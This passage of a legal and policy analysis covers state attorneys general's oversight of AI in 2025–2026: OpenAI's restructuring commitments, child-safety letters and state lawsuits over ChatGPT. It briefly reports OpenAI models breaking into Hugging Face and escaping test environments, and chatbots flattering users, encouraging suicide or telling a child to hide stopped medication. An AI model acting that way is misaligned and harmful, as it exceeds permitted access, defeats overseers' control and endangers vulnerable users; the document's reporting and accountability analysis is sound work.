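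Most of these proposals would therefore remove the clearer state rules and keep the vaguer ones. A developer would no longer have to follow SB 53's published requirements, but an attorney general could still sue it over an "unfair" practice or an "unreasonable" interference. People who object mainly to rules made by lawsuit have reason to doubt these proposals, unless Congress also sets detailed duties of its own.

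### The attorneys general's reply

On 24 September 2026, attorneys general from 26 states and territories, led by Letitia James of New York, called on Congress to regulate AI immediately. Their letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it warned that "unchecked AI endangers Americans" (Connecticut Daily Intel, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). They asked for federal oversight of safety testing and public findings after incidents. They also asked Congress to leave state laws in place and give state officials full authority to enforce the new federal protections (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026).

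The 2026 letter's signers called themselves bipartisan, although they seem to have included only one Republican. Republican opposition to preemption was broader in 2025. That May, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ten-year moratorium, and in November, 36 signed a letter against preemption. The 2026 letter asked for much more, including international cooperation to prevent harmful superintelligence, so a Republican who opposed preemption could still have declined to sign it.

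The attorneys general agree with their critics that the country needs national safety standards. They disagree about whether those standards should replace state law and who should enforce them. Congress has combined federal rules with state enforcement before. Under the federal children's online privacy law, a state attorney general can sue a company but must normally notify the FTC first, and the FTC can join the case. A similar arrangement for frontier AI would give developers one set of duties and let a state act if federal officials did not. Judges could still interpret those duties differently, and an ambitious attorney general could bring a weak case.

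Some of the industry also wants to limit preemption. Jung reports that Anthropic argues courts should read any preemption law narrowly, "with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". Jung supports federal oversight but concludes that Congress is too divided to displace state rules broadly, which leaves the states in control for now.

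## Whether OpenAI kept its commitments in the first year

By early December 2026, OpenAI had kept most of the promises that outsiders can easily check, such as staying in California and leaving the nonprofit in control. The promises that matter most for safety are harder to assess because they depend on contracts and meetings that neither the company nor the attorneys general have made public.

Opponents of the deal wrote the two main reviews of the year. Not For Private Gain went through the agreements paragraph by paragraph in September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card* followed in October. It is apparently by the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, because it cites a May letter to Bonta as written by the same people, and the Economic Security Project says EyesOnOpenAI asked him that month to revisit the deal. Both groups had reason to look for failures, so their findings in OpenAI's favor are especially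 credible. Most of the evidence in this table comes from Not For Private Gain.

| Commitment (paragraph of the California memorandum) | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters stay in California (1) | Met | OpenAI is still based in San Francisco |
| Foundation controls the PBC through Class N stock (2, 7) | Met | It still holds the stock, and there is no sign that the PBC has bypassed its approval rights |
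| Mission stays the same (3) | Disputed | Critics say safety left the mission, but Not For Private Gain found no change since the restructuring |
| PBC publishes the OpenAI Charter (4) | Met | The charter is on OpenAI's website, including the promise to assist a safer project |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety (8) | Disputed | The rule is in the PBC's certificate, but critics doubt that directors follow it |
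| Contract gives the committee an approval right (9) | Not publicly known | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| Committee chair stays off the PBC's board (10) | Met | Zico Kolter still held the post in September |
| Committee can halt a release (11) | Met | Kolter testified that it formally asked for two delays |
| OpenAI keeps reducing risks to teenagers (12) | Disputed | It launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, but Florida is suing over its protections |
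| PBC supplies the Foundation with staff and resources (13) | Disputed | The Foundation has no known staff for overseeing the PBC |
| Second nonprofit-only director within a year (14) | Met | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| Most PBC directors are independent (15) | Disputed | Most have business ties to OpenAI or its market |
| Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees (16) | Not publicly known | OpenAI has not confirmed who sits on the committees |
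| Public report at least once a year (17) | Possibly breached | There was none by early September, and apparently none since |
| Meetings and timely information (18) | Disputed | The meetings are private, and California accuses OpenAI of withholding information |
| 21 days' notice of major changes (19) | Not publicly known | No change that would require notice has come to light |
| Yearly training for directors on both boards (21) | Not publicly known | OpenAI has not confirmed that it took place |

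### The second nonprofit-only director

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. From 2017 to 2021, he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The Foundation announced that he would also join the Safety and Security Committee and serve as a nonvoting observer on the PBC's board. He kept his job as an adviser at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and any matters involving OpenAI.

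His appointment may not satisfy the California memorandum. In paragraph 14, OpenAI promised that within a year "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. If "current" means current in October 2025, one of the directors already in office had to leave the PBC's board, and none seems to have done so.

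Delaware's condition avoids the problem. The Delaware Department of Justice describes it as requiring at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on the PBC's board, and Christiano and Kolter plainly qualify. A California judge would probably accept Christiano too, since "current" could also describe anyone who is a director when the year ends. The Report Card dismissed the appointment as looking like a "PR move" during an uproar over safety, but agreed that it met the requirement.

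The appointment may help the committee more than the board. If the committee's four earlier members all stayed, two of its five members are now independent of the PBC's board, up from one of four. Christiano also has the technical background that critics wanted, but the other three members can still outvote him and Kolter.

### The word "safely" and the mission

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The Report Card made this part of its verdict on AI safety: "Removed safety from its mission and has dismantled safety teams since".

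A change in OpenAI's public wording of its mission does not prove that it broke its promise. Changing the mission that the agreements protect would be a serious breach, but paragraph 3 of the California memorandum fixes the nonprofit's mission "as currently codified in its Certificate of Incorporation" and requires the PBC to have the same one. A company can rewrite a mission statement on its website or in a tax return without changing its certificate, which it can amend only by a formal filing with the state of Delaware.

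Descriptions of the protected mission also differ. Not For Private Gain described it as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without mentioning safety, and marked OpenAI as compliant because the mission had not publicly changed since the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice used the same words but added "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". Proving a breach would require showing that the certificate lost its reference to safety after OpenAI signed. Neither Not For Private Gain's review nor the Report Card's verdict shows that, so the accusation remains unproven.

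The wording still matters, because the mission is the only thing directors may consider when they decide on safety. A catastrophe clearly would not benefit humanity, but the word "safely" would make it harder for a director to argue for an early release on the grounds that a model's medical benefits outweighed a modest risk. The agreements also protect the nonprofit's mission less firmly than they could. OpenAI promised that that mission would stay the same "as of the Recapitalization", and the 21-day notice rule mentions only changes to the PBC's mission.

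The second half of the Report Card's verdict is about four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, the last of them its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks. Closing them may have made OpenAI less safe, but the agreements do not require the company to keep any particular team.

### What the Safety and Security Committee did

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter, who testified on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, as quoted by Not For Private Gain. The committee caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said the committee had met no pushback.

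The delays are encouraging, since critics had doubted that part-time directors would ever hold up a product. But Kolter did not publicly identify the models or explain the committee's concerns. The nonprofit's board gave the committee its powers in September 2024, so one or both delays could have come before the 2025 agreements. They show that the committee could act, but not that the attorneys general made it more willing to do so.

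It is also unclear what the committee knew before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI said afterward that the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain wants to know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from the company's test environments. If managers had kept it uninformed, its approval right would have been of little use, because it could not object to tests it did not know about.

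The Foundation hired its first full-time employees in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. Its announced hires were for grants and general operations. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not and called it a "grantmaking organization". He said the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

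Taylor's answer does not prove a breach. Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to supply the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, so OpenAI breaches it only by refusing a reasonable request. The more likely problem is that the Foundation never made one. The Report Card goes too far in saying that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly.

The committee can demand more than OpenAI's own risk thresholds require, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to keep those thresholds strict or up to date. OpenAI set them in its Preparedness Framework, which it had not revised since April 2025. The framework called for an update before any model reached a "critical" level of capability. By September 2026, OpenAI had decided that its forthcoming Astra model might be at that level for hacking, but it still had not written the update.

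OpenAI paused many of its Astra training and testing runs while it improved security, and it promised to revise the framework. In May it had also published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker because it leaves out the first framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level. California can penalize OpenAI under SB 53 for breaking the second framework, but the stricter promises in the first are much harder to enforce.

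### The annual report and the meetings

The annual report is one of the simplest promises to check. Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate its progress toward the mission. The first anniversary of the restructuring was 28 October 2026. Not For Private Gain found no report in early September, and none seems to have appeared since. OpenAI could argue that "annually" gives it until the end of the calendar year, because the paragraph sets no date. If no report comes out by then, OpenAI will find it hard to deny a breach.

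A late report would matter mainly because it is the only document the agreements require OpenAI to publish about its own performance. Not For Private Gain asked the company to explain in the report which decisions count as "safety and security", when the committee had delayed a model, and how managers had told the committee about incidents. The agreements do not require the report to include any of this.

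The public knows even less about the contract that gives the committee its approval right. OpenAI had to send it promptly to California's attorney general, so Bonta's office may well have a copy. OpenAI's leaders were also supposed to be available for about six meetings in the first year, but neither side has said whether they met or what they discussed.

Bonta's lawsuit of November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident suggests that the exchange of information went badly. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A poor answer to a subpoena does not automatically breach the memorandum. But OpenAI promised in paragraph 18 to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations",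 and it would struggle to show that it had done so if it withheld details of safety failures. No judge has yet ruled on the accusation.

### Business ties among the directors

The PBC's board looks less independent than it did when the deal closed. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY, to the board. Both banks are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the nine directors then had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman did not.

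OpenAI can still say it kept its promise, because the PBC's board decides which of its members are independent. To challenge that, an attorney general would have to show that the board's judgment was unreasonable or made in bad faith, which would be hard to prove.

About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion deal with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares, according to the Report Card. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. Even if the purchase was a good one, what matters under the agreements is whether directors with a personal stake took part in the decision. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

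### How an attorney general would enforce the agreements

To enforce the memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court, California's attorney general would have to prove that OpenAI broke a specific promise and ask for a suitable order. If the PBC had not published its annual report, a judge could order it to do so and hold it in contempt if it refused. A claim that directors weighed profits against safety would be far harder to prove without a record of their reasons.

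OpenAI's one general defense would be to argue that some of its promises only describe how it was organized on the day the deal closed. The memorandum calls them "Representations" that OpenAI will implement "as part of the Recapitalization". This argument is weak for duties that recur every year or quarter, and paragraph 27 keeps the memorandum in force until both sides agree to end it. The argument is more plausible for the mission, given the words "as of the Recapitalization".

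Bonta's consent also depended on OpenAI having disclosed every important fact during his review, so a promise broken a year later would not necessarily violate that condition. For later breaches, he would have to rely on the memorandum or on charity law, which lets a judge remove directors in serious cases.

So far Bonta has relied on other laws. His November suit names both the Foundation and the PBC, but its title page cites only the statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those claims allow civil penalties and a court order to end the danger, while the memorandum sets no penalty. His lawyers may also not have to prove what directors were thinking. The choice suggests the memorandum's safety promises are less useful in court than supporters hoped, at least as a first resort.

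EyesOnOpenAI and other members of the public did not sign the memorandum. They can send Bonta evidence and ask him to act, but he decides whether to enforce the memorandum.

### What Musk could not win

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose without an attorney general. He had given the organization $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he wanted OpenAI and its investor Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and a judge to dismantle the for-profit company.

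Elon Musk lost his case against OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline, according to Fortune (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

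The verdict therefore did not clear OpenAI of betraying its mission. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust" and that he planned to appeal. OpenAI's lawyers had also argued that Musk gave his money without conditions and so had no charitable trust to enforce, but the jury never had to decide that question.

Neither defense would help OpenAI much against Bonta or Jennings. An attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries and does not need to have donated anything. The 2025 agreements are also too recent for a three-year deadline to have passed on any breach of them. But Musk's suit put Kolter and Taylor on the witness stand, which the attorneys general had not done, and their testimony is still the best public evidence of how the nonprofit oversees the company.

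### The delayed share offering

In 2025 OpenAI needed the two attorneys general to let its restructuring go ahead, because investors had made their money conditional on it. The attorneys general have less power over the planned share offering. The memorandum does not require their consent to an offering, and the 21-day notice rule applies only if OpenAI also changes the PBC's mission, the rights of the Class N stock or who controls the PBC. OpenAI also needs money less urgently, having raised $122 billion from private investors in March 2026.

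OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. The delay gives the attorneys general more time to seek changes to the boards or the committee's contract before the public owns shares.

OpenAI must tell investors in its public offering about any major lawsuit, so it has a reason to settle with California before it sells shares. The pressure to settle should be greatest once it has set a date for the offering. Until then, a company with plenty of private money can afford to keep fighting. After the offering, the attorneys general would keep their rights under the 2025 agreements but would have no pending deal to delay.

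## Whether warning letters on child safety change products

The promise about teenagers in the California memorandum is vague, yet OpenAI has made several changes to how ChatGPT treats them since the summer of 2025. Attorneys general had been sending AI companies letters that asked for such changes but had no legal force.

Attorneys general sent three major letters about chatbots between August and December 2025. Two of them wrote to OpenAI in September, when its restructuring still needed their consent, and OpenAI publicly gave them some credit. The other two letters, each with more than 40 signatures, went to the whole industry, and there is much less evidence that they changed anything.

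### The August letter to 13 companies

On 25 August 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states and two territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They also wrote to Replika, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI) and other makers of companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship or romance. Illinois, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee led the effort, according to NAAG's *Joint Letter to AI Industry Leaders on Child Safety*.

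Earlier that month, Reuters had published Meta's internal chatbot guidelines, one of which called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", as quoted in 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti considered this worse than a malfunction. An algorithm that goes astray "can be fixed", he said in his office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), but people running a company had chosen to "affirmatively authorize grooming".

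The letter (NAAG, 2025) contains little legal detail. The attorneys general wrote that the chatbots' conduct "appears to be prohibited by our respective criminal laws" and that companies have a legal obligation to children as consumers. Their clearest instruction was "Don't hurt kids," and they cited no statute, requested no specific test or safeguard, and set no deadline.

Any company could claim to meet that standard. Replika told 404 Media that it shared the attorneys general's commitment and had designed its product only for adults. Meta declined to comment on the letter. But by early September it had introduced controls to stop its chatbots from talking with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and inappropriate romance, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. The controls addressed the problem the attorneys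 general had raised, but they were just as much a response to Reuters's reporting. Two senators had also demanded an explanation from Meta, so the dates don't show how much the letter contributed.

### The September letter to OpenAI

Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board on 5 September that "whatever safeguards were in place did not work." They cited the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April after long conversations with ChatGPT, and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Raine's parents had sued the company in August.

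The attorneys general of California and Delaware relied on charity law this time. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025), a summary by lawyers at Kelley Drye, quotes their reminder that OpenAI's recapitalization "is subject to review". They argued that OpenAI had to make sure it did no harm before it could benefit humanity. According to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*, they asked for information about its safety precautions and governance, and for immediate remedial action. The letter did not list product changes in detail.

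OpenAI had an obvious reason to respond, because its restructuring could be in jeopardy if it did not make its tools safe, as Miller (2025) reported in *OpenAI approval for transition to for-profit hinges on safety, US states warn*. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, replied the same day that the company was "fully committed" to addressing the concerns, according to The Tribune's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI, other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

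Altman and other senior executives met Bonta that month. In an interview carried by Insurance Journal (*California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025), Bonta said he thought Altman was "authentically committed" to fixing the problems, but he also pointed out that the restructuring gave OpenAI an incentive beyond user safety. He also wanted the company to verify users' ages.

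OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September. The company wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it had worked with policymakers, "including the Attorneys General of California and Delaware", to help inform its approach. This is the clearest credit any of the companies gave attorneys general for a change to a chatbot, but it is modest, since OpenAI also credited outside experts and the advocacy group Common Sense Media and did not mention the letter.

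In August, before Bonta and Jennings wrote, OpenAI had also pledged to make changes, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT introduces new parental controls amid concerns over teen safety*. So the Raine family's suit probably started the work. Bonta and Jennings may have influenced the details or made OpenAI move faster, but it is hard to know which without early drafts of the controls.

### The December letter and its 16 demands

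On 9 December, 42 attorneys general wrote to the same 13 companies. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) names Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts as the leaders. Bonta did not sign, although 11 of the 13 companies had California addresses. Jennings signed despite having made a deal with OpenAI, so such a deal did not by itself keep an attorney general from joining.

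This letter covered adults as well as children. It mainly concerned "sycophantic" outputs, in which a model flatters or agrees with a user to win approval, and "delusional" outputs, which are false or likely to mislead, including those in which a chatbot pretends to be a person. The letter, as published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), links chatbots to several deaths, hospitalizations for psychosis, poisonings and domestic violence. It also describes reported conversations in which chatbots encouraged eating disorders or told a child who had stopped taking prescribed medication how to hide this from their parents.

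The attorneys general blamed part of the problem on a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. People often like to hear that they are right, so a developer that gives too much weight to "thumbs-up" ratings can train a model to confirm false or dangerous beliefs. OpenAI had acknowledged in May 2025 that such behavior could raise safety concerns.

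The attorneys general made a much fuller legal argument than in August. They cited state laws that require companies to warn users of risks and protect children's privacy online, and that prohibit selling defective products and using unfair or deceptive practices. They also cited Maryland and Vermont statutes on the design of online services for children. They argued that some conversations might break criminal laws against encouraging crimes or suicide, or laws against giving mental health advice without a license. The criminal theories are the least certain, because prosecutors usually have to prove what a person knew or intended, and a company may not have known about a particular conversation.

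They asked each company to commit to 16 measures, which included:

- testing models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and publishing the results
- allowing independent audits that state and federal regulators could review
- letting outside researchers test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval
- keeping a public log of incidents and telling users who had seen potentially harmful outputs
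- naming the executives responsible for safety and making safety part of how the company judges their performance
- recalling a product if the company could not stop dangerous outputs
- showing a permanent warning on the screen where users type
- adapting conversations to a user's age, and publishing rules for when to alert parents, police or mental health professionals

Some of these demands would be hard to apply. The attorneys general defined "delusional" so broadly that it would cover ordinary factual mistakes, and a company might struggle to decide what belonged in its incident log. A recall is more practical than it may sound, because a company can replace an online model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did in the spring of 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering update to ChatGPT.

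In their December letter, the attorneys general also asked companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". OpenAI had accepted a similar rule for its directors six weeks earlier so that its restructuring could go ahead. The attorneys general offered the 12 other companies nothing comparable in return.

| | August 2025 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
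| Senders | 44 attorneys general | California and Delaware | 42 attorneys general |
| Recipients | 13 companies | OpenAI's board | The same 13 companies |
| Main cause for concern | Meta's guidelines on romantic chats with children | Deaths in California and Connecticut | Deaths, psychosis and harmful chats with children |
| Legal basis | Criminal and consumer law, with no statutes named | Charity law and the review of the recapitalization | Consumer, product safety, privacy and criminal law |
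| What the senders wanted | Protection for children, with few details | Information and immediate remedial action | 16 listed measures |
| Deadline | None | None reported, but OpenAI was waiting for approval | 16 January 2026 |

Companies had 38 days to commit to the December measures, though they did not have to complete them by then. The attorneys general also asked companies to meet with the Pennsylvania and New Jersey offices and told them to reply by email, so some may have made commitments in private. No company seems to have publicly accepted all the measures by the deadline.

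### What companies changed

OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link a teenager's account to their own. The teenager's account then gets stricter limits on graphic content, sexual or violent roleplay and extreme beauty ideals. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off its voice and memory features. If OpenAI's software detects possible self-harm, a small team reviews the case and contacts the parents if it finds signs of acute distress.

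These protections depended on families choosing to use them. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) pointed out that teenagers could turn the controls off. A teenager could not change the settings on a linked account but could unlink it, and OpenAI would then notify the parent. Teenagers whose parents never linked an account did not get the extra limits that came with linking.

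Age prediction, software that estimates whether a user is under 18, was meant to fill that gap. OpenAI was already building it in September 2025. On 18 August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age in that range or its software estimates that they are under 18.

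The teen version restricts conversations about suicide, self-harm and romance, and offers homework help meant to teach students instead of writing their essays. It also stops the chatbot from suggesting that it has personal feelings, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026). That restriction, which applies only to teenagers, comes close to what the attorneys general wanted in December, because they had counted a chatbot posing as a person among the "delusional" outputs.

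Character.AI made a more drastic change, announcing on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. The company said it had seen news reports and received questions from regulators about how such conversations might affect teenagers.

| Date | Company | Change for minors | Pressure in the preceding months |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 5 September 2025 | Meta | Limits on chats about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and romance | Reuters reports, senators' questions, August letter |
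| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls and alerts to parents | Raine suit, August and September letters, talks with Bonta |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI | Announced end of open-ended character chats for under-18s | Lawsuits, August letter, federal inquiry, new California law |
| By June 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction, and no advertising aimed at children | Lawsuits, all three letters |
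| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens | Subpoena from several states, Florida's suit, private suits |

### How much the letters contributed

Companies faced many other pressures, so the letters cannot be credited with every change that followed. Private lawsuits threatened to cost companies money and expose their internal documents. In 2025 a watchdog group had researchers pose as vulnerable 13-year-olds, and ChatGPT gave them detailed plans for drug use and dangerous diets and would compose a suicide letter, according to Ortutay. This publicity would have embarrassed OpenAI even if no attorney general had written to it.

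In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measured and limited the effects of companion chatbots on children. Those orders were compulsory, unlike the attorneys general's letters. They probably gave Character.AI a stronger reason to change than the August letter did, since the company had to answer detailed questions about its own product.

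California's legislature was also considering two bills on companion chatbots. SB 243 would let people sue over harm from the chatbots. The stricter AB 1064 would bar companies from offering them to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit conversations, and would let the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation. Technology groups preferred SB 243, according to LexisNexis (2025). Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025.

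Bonta did not think warnings were enough. A week after writing to OpenAI, he endorsed AB 1064, saying that "we cannot wait for companies" to put children's well-being ahead of profit (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). His warnings and his support for the bill may have reinforced each other, because a company that improved its product quickly could argue that a stricter law was unnecessary.

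The September letter is the most likely to have had some influence. OpenAI credited the attorneys general, sent its chief executive to meet one of them and launched its controls within a month. The company also needed their consent to restructure. Less than eight weeks after the letter, it promised in the California memorandum to keep reducing risks to teenagers. But the Raines had also sued OpenAI, so it would probably have added some controls anyway.

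The case that the December letter changed products is weaker. OpenAI had introduced alerts to parents and begun work on age prediction before the attorneys general demanded rules on alerts and age-appropriate conversations. It launched ChatGPT for Teens eight months after the letter, when several states had already subpoenaed it and Florida had sued. ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) connected the launch to "a string of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people".

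### The demands that companies did not visibly meet

Most of the changes protect minors, but three of the five fatal incidents the attorneys general described individually in December involved adults: a 76-year-old in New Jersey, a 35-year-old in Florida, and a 56-year-old in Connecticut and his 83-year-old mother. Parental controls and ChatGPT for Teens would not have helped any of them. The attorneys general had asked for warnings, tests and recalls that would apply to every user.

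Changing a product is also different from accepting oversight. A new setting for teenagers takes some engineering time, and parents may like it. A public incident log could give lawyers evidence for the next lawsuit, and an independent audit could reveal problems that the company would prefer to handle privately. Unsurprisingly, companies chose product changes. OpenAI's response to the states' subpoena in June 2026 followed the same pattern. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reports that the company highlighted age prediction, parental tools, its ban on advertising to children, and safeguards that direct people in difficult situations to help.

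Companies may still have met some of the other demands without announcing it. Frontier developers already tested models before release and often published some of the results. But the attorneys general wanted independent auditors and outside researchers to check such work, and none of the changes for minors let outsiders do so. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may not provide that check, because they focus on catastrophic risks and will not necessarily examine whether a chatbot flatters a vulnerable user.

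OpenAI also only partly met Bonta's request for age verification. It chose to predict users' ages, which spares most of them from showing identification but can produce mistakes. The company said it would apply the teen settings when it was unsure, but a child who writes like an adult and claims to be one could still end up in the ordinary version.

### What a letter can do that a suit cannot

A letter is quick and can reach a whole industry. In August, attorneys general wrote to 13 companies within weeks of the Reuters reports. To sue the companies separately, they would have needed evidence against each one and claims under each state's law. The letter also let them ask for safeguards from companies that had not yet caused any known harm in their states.

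Like a settlement, a letter can also cover measures that a judge probably wouldn't order, such as tying executives' performance reviews to safety. The December list gives attorneys general a ready set of terms to ask for if they negotiate with a chatbot company.

A warning can also strengthen a later lawsuit. After December 2025, the 13 companies would find it hard to claim they didn't know that attorneys general considered sycophantic outputs dangerous. That could help most in Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming, where an attorney general may have to prove that a business knowingly broke consumer law. The attorneys general of all three states signed both multistate letters. They would still have to link a company's knowledge to the practice they were suing over.

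A more specific letter can put more pressure on a single company. Bonta sent xAI a cease and desist letter over sexual images made with its Grok model, demanding that the company immediately stop conduct he described as illegal. The August letter was less definite, and in December the attorneys general wrote only that failing to adopt adequate safeguards "may violate our respective laws".

Warning letters become less persuasive if no legal action follows. Florida's attorney general signed both multistate letters and then sued OpenAI in June 2026. Several states also sent the company a subpoena that month, five months after the December letter's deadline. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general about the subpoena, but none responded that day, so it is unclear whether the subpoena was related to OpenAI's answer to the December letter, if it gave one.

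## State lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users

A company can ignore a letter, but it has to respond to a subpoena or a lawsuit. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and by the middle of that month several other states had subpoenaed the company. Eight more states sued on 14 October, and Texas followed later that month. These ten suits are mainly about harm to ChatGPT users. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes California's November suit as also covering the development of dangerous models.

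### Florida's ten counts

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued in state court in Highlands County and asked for a jury trial. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides, helped people plan mass shootings and became addictive to children while OpenAI advertised it as safe. Its ten counts are based on seven legal theories.

| Theory | Counts | What Florida has to show | Must ChatGPT be a product? |
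|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair or unconscionable practices | 1, 2 | OpenAI's conduct substantially injured consumers, or its terms were one-sided and left them no real choice | No |
| Deception | 3 | OpenAI said or left out something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | No |
| Children's privacy | 4 | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without proper notice and parental consent | No |
| Negligence and gross negligence | 5, 6 | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, or consciously disregarded a danger, and caused foreseeable harm | No |
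| Strict product liability | 7, 8 | ChatGPT had a defective design or inadequate warnings, which caused harm | Yes |
| Fraud | 9 | OpenAI made a false statement about safety that consumers relied on | No |
| Public nuisance | 10 | OpenAI's conduct harmed public health or the community | No |

Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defect even if it was careful. Courts developed the doctrine for physical goods, and OpenAI denies that it applies to a chatbot. In private suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If a judge agreed in the state's case, Florida would lose two of its ten counts.

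To prove a design defect, Florida argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, and that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design. Some of its examples, such as listening to the company's own scientists, concern management rather than product design. A better example involves GPT-4o, which several people in the complaint used. Florida says this model came with a memory of past conversations and a stronger tendency to flatter, both on by default. OpenAI could have left the memory off until a user turned it on, and an expert witness could test whether that would have made harmful conversations less likely.

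Deception should be easier to prove. In its consumer case, Florida quotes OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which a jury can compare with what the chatbot told teenagers. Florida also quotes a statement that safety is "core to our mission", the same mission that gave California and Delaware their authority under charity law. OpenAI could defend that statement as a description of its goals that no reasonable customer would take as a guarantee.

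Florida borrowed the standards of the federal children's online privacy law for its privacy count but sued only under state law. It alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT and that a child can open an account by entering a false date of birth. OpenAI tried to keep the case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Florida probably helped its argument for returning the case by disclaiming any federal claim.

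Florida also brings nine of the counts, all except fraud, against Sam Altman. A chief executive is not liable just for holding the job, so Florida alleges that he personally chose which features to release and pushed GPT-4o out without enough safety review. If Florida proves this, Altman could owe penalties himself, which gives him a personal reason to settle.

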